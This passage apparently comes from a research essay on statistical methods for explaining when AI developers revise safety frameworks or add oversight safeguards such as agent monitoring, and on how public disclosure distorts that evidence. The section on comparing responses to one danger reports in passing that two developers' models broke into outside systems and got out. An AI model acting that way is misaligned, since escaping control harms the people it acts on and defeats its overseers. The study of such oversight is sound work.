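Searching for several causes at once can also make almost any revision seem to have a cause. If funding rounds, product launches, legal deadlines, rivals' releases and incidents each fall near a third of all dates, independently of one another, then 87% of dates are near at least one of them.

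Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, give a more general version of this calculation. As an example, they use it to test whether floods have triggered epidemics. If *N* rounds fall at random in a period of *T* days, and each covers *w* days, the chance that a revision is near at least one round is

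1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*N*.

If five funding rounds are placed at random in 900 days, with a 60-day window around each, a framework revision has a 29% chance of falling within a window. The chance is less than a third because the windows sometimes overlap. The probability that two or more of five revisions match is then about 0.45. Donges and colleagues warn that their formulas are reliable only for large numbers of events and recommend computer simulations for small ones. For safety frameworks, a simulation could keep the real spacing between revisions, shift the whole series to a random starting date thousands of times, and count how often the shifted dates match the funding rounds at least as well as the real ones do.

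Their method also distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse, how many revisions followed a funding round and how many funding rounds were followed by a revision. Suppose a developer made five revisions, and four of them (80%) came within 30 days after a funding round, each after a different round. If the developer closed ten rounds, only 40% of the rounds were followed by a revision in that time. Any report of a pattern should give both figures, because the six rounds without a revision are also evidence.

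To combine data from several developers, we should do what Donges and colleagues did with countries. They compared each country's epidemics only with floods in that country, then added up the matches. Similarly, a revision by OpenAI should count as a match only if it is close in time to one of OpenAI's funding rounds.

### A model with all the causes

An event-history model can consider several causes at once. It estimates the chance that something happens in a given month to a company to which it hasn't yet happened. For a safeguard such as monitoring all internal agents, the model could be

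*h* = *h*₀ × exp(*b*₁*Hazard* + *b*₂*Growth* + *b*₃*Funding* + *b*₄*Deadline* + *b*₅*Rivals*).

Here *h* is roughly the chance that a developer adopts the safeguard this month, and *h*₀ is the chance when all five causes are at zero. The other terms need careful definitions:

- *Hazard* measures how serious the developer's recent test results and incidents were, counted from the day it learned of them.
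- *Growth* is the recent rise in its revenue or, better, the rise its managers were forecasting at the time.
- *Funding* is 1 if the developer has just closed a funding round and 0 otherwise. The months before a round need a separate term, because a company may publish policies before a round and hire staff afterwards.
- *Deadline* is 1 if a legal duty that covers the developer will take effect within, say, six months.
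- *Rivals* is the share of other developers that have already adopted the safeguard. Testing for a race would require another term, for the developer's lead over its closest competitor.

Each *b* measures how strongly a cause is associated with adoption when the others stay the same. Suppose *h*₀ is 2% a month and *b*₄ is 1.1. A coming deadline then multiplies the monthly chance of adoption by exp(1.1), or about three, which raises it to about 6%. If enough rivals have adopted the safeguard to multiply the chance by another 1.5, it reaches about 9%.

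The analysis also includes the months in which a developer doesn't add the safeguard. A developer that has several alarming test results and never adds it therefore lowers the estimate for *Hazard*. A list of safeguards that followed test results would leave that developer out. Researchers usually measure the causes in an earlier period than the adoption, so that they don't mistake an effect of the safeguard for its cause.

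#### Why there are too few developers

The amount of information in such a model depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of companies or months. *Survival Analysis Part III*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends at least ten events for each factor, so a model with five causes would need at least 50.

Zhu counts seven developers that have published more than one labelled version of their safety framework, with 19 revisions among them, or fewer than four for each cause. Estimates from these revisions would mostly describe Anthropic, which made eight, and xAI, which made four. Google DeepMind made three, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver made one each. Counting revisions also wouldn't measure new safeguards, since most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

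Adding a term for each company, to allow for lasting differences between them, makes the shortage worse. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that researchers should count every quantity a model has to estimate, not just the named factors. Seven developers would need six extra terms, leaving fewer than two revisions for each estimated quantity. The rule of ten is only rough, and Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, argue that the number of events per factor isn't enough to determine whether a sample is large enough. But 19 revisions would be too few here under all but a very lenient rule.

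More months of data won't help much if the causes keep rising and falling together. If a developer's revenue, funding and dangerous capabilities all rise in the same quarters, researchers can't tell which one affects its oversight investment. A legal deadline that covers every developer creates a similar problem, because researchers can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened to the whole industry that month.

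### What such models have found elsewhere

Researchers have used event-history models on practices that resemble safety frameworks. *The Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001 across Korean Business Firms* (Baek, 2014) studied an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact. To be certified, a company must set environmental targets, train staff, audit itself and review its procedures.

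Baek followed 982 South Korean manufacturers from 1996 to 2011 and dated each company's adoption of the standard from its first certified site. By the end, 580 had adopted it. Each company contributed one observation for every year until it adopted, giving 9,947 in total. The main model had eight factors, or more than 70 adoptions per factor.

The factors associated with adoption changed over time. Until 2003, chemical companies were about twice as likely as others to adopt in a given year, and more profitable companies were more likely to adopt. Neither difference was statistically significant from 2004. Exports, debt and a company's age became significant instead. In those years, a company that exported half its output was about 50% more likely to adopt than a similar company that exported nothing. Baek concludes that early adopters wanted a competitive advantage and later ones wanted to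 look legitimate.

That conclusion depends on what each factor represents. Baek treats chemical companies' early adoption as a search for advantage, but these companies also handle dangerous substances, so they may have been responding to risk. Debt is an equally indirect measure of pressure from investors. A study of AI developers would have the same problem if it used revenue to measure commercial motives, because revenue also reflects how many people use the product. Baek's sample also includes only companies still publicly traded in 2011, so it leaves out those that failed earlier.

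When Baek moved the dividing line to 2008, only 61 adoptions were left in the later period, and the effects of exports and debt were no longer significant. Baek suspects that there were too few adoptions to detect them. AI safety frameworks have been revised only a third as many times.

In a separate analysis of pollution from 2004 to 2011, Baek found that adopting the standard had no effect on changes in companies' emissions. A model could therefore explain well why companies adopt a practice without showing that the practice is effective.

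Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) also found that the causes of adopting ISO 14001 changed over time, though in a slightly different way. Government pressure mattered more early on, while trade and the spread of other management standards mattered more later. Both studies are a reason not to assume that whatever prompted AI developers' first frameworks in 2023 still explains revisions in 2026.

In *The Characteristics of Firms that Hire Chief Risk Officers*, Pagach and Warr (2008) studied 138 companies that announced between 1992 and 2005 that they had appointed a senior executive to manage risk. Larger companies were more likely to make such an appointment, but companies whose market value had recently grown fast were less likely. Size and growth can thus have opposite effects, so a study of AI developers should measure them separately. The result for growth disappeared, however, in a smaller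 sample with 77 appointments. Pagach and Warr think an earlier study found few significant factors partly because it had only 26 appointments.

### Comparisons that need less data

With so few developers, comparing two or three cases that differ in one possible cause and are nearly the same in the others may be more informative than a large statistical model.

#### One law and different revenues

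California's law applies to large frontier developers regardless of how fast their sales are growing. If revenue matters more to them than the law, the fastest-growing developers should invest the most in oversight, and the timing of each developer's investments should follow its own sales growth rather than the law's deadline.

New York's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue allows a sharper comparison. A developer with revenue of $550 million and another with $450 million may have similar models and customers, but only the larger one has the new duties. A difference that appears between them in January 2027 would probably be due to the law. But very few developers may be this close to the threshold, and one just below it may prepare early because it expects to cross it.

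#### One danger and different responses

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both broken into outside systems, only OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026. Competition could help explain the difference, but so could the different ways the models got out.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models would make these causes easier to separate. If researchers told every developer about it on the same day, outsiders could compare how long each took to fix it and how many legitimate requests each fix blocked. They could then check whether developers with more revenue or a smaller lead over competitors responded differently.

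Comparing several dangers within one release may be even better, because all the tests for a single model share the same launch date, customers, investors and competitors. If the biology results are alarming and the cybersecurity results are reassuring, and the developer adds testers only for biology, its overall revenue can't explain the difference. A developer that releases several models a year would provide many such comparisons. Researchers would still need to account for some dangers being cheaper to test for or mattering more to customers.

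#### One company before and after a shock

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised a huge amount of money at once, while its models probably didn't become much more dangerous that week. Its oversight may already have been growing, so we would need figures from several months before the sale, as well as after it, to tell whether that growth sped up.

Without such figures, a comparison of before and after can mislead. In Zhu's data, the share of changed commitments that developers weakened fell from 78% to 72% after California's law took effect, which looks like an improvement, but the share of changes that their accounts didn't mention at all rose from 23% to 35%. Zhu doesn't attribute either shift to the law, because there were so few revisions before and after it took effect.

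It also helps to compare companies with similar records of obeying the law and keeping promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. If a developer that has broken earlier promises breaks another after a funding round, its record may explain this better than the funding does.

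### What public data leave out

All these methods depend on developers' public accounts, which can distort the results even when every statement in them is true.

Companies choose what to publish. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* examined an American policy that encouraged companies to report their own violations of environmental law. It compared all 551 companies that reported themselves over two years with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations came to light in other ways. Large companies were more likely to report themselves. The self-reported violations tended to be failures to file reports rather than more serious ones, such as illegal emissions. If AI developers behave the same way, the incidents they publish will make the typical danger look milder than it is, and larger developers may appear to have more incidents only because they report more.

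Developers can also keep safeguards secret. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for safeguards they hadn't disclosed, although only one of the eight White House commitments covered public reporting. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores. They may have had better safeguards or just more staff to write about them.

Changes in what a developer discloses can create a false link between revenue and oversight. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards and describes four of them. Its revenue grows, it hires a communications team, and the next year it describes eight. Its public score doubles, although its safeguards are the same. A new law or an embarrassing incident can also raise a company's score by leading it to describe safeguards it already had.

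Developers also often announce work well after it starts. If a developer starts monitoring its agents in March, raises money in May and announces the monitoring in June, the funding will appear to have come first. Pagach and Warr acknowledge this weakness in their data, since a company's first announcement of a risk officer may not have been its first appointment. Baek found 12 companies whose certification dates differed between sources, and used the earliest date for each.

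We can record the earliest and latest days on which a safeguard could have started, rather than a single date. Suppose a developer announces a new monitor on 18 August and mentions that it wasn't running on 20 July. If the monitor was working by the announcement, it started between those dates. An incident on 11 July could have caused it. A funding round on 1 September couldn't have paid for it, although the developer may have been expecting the round. A test result on 7 August could have come before or after the monitor started, and we can't tell which without a more precise start date.
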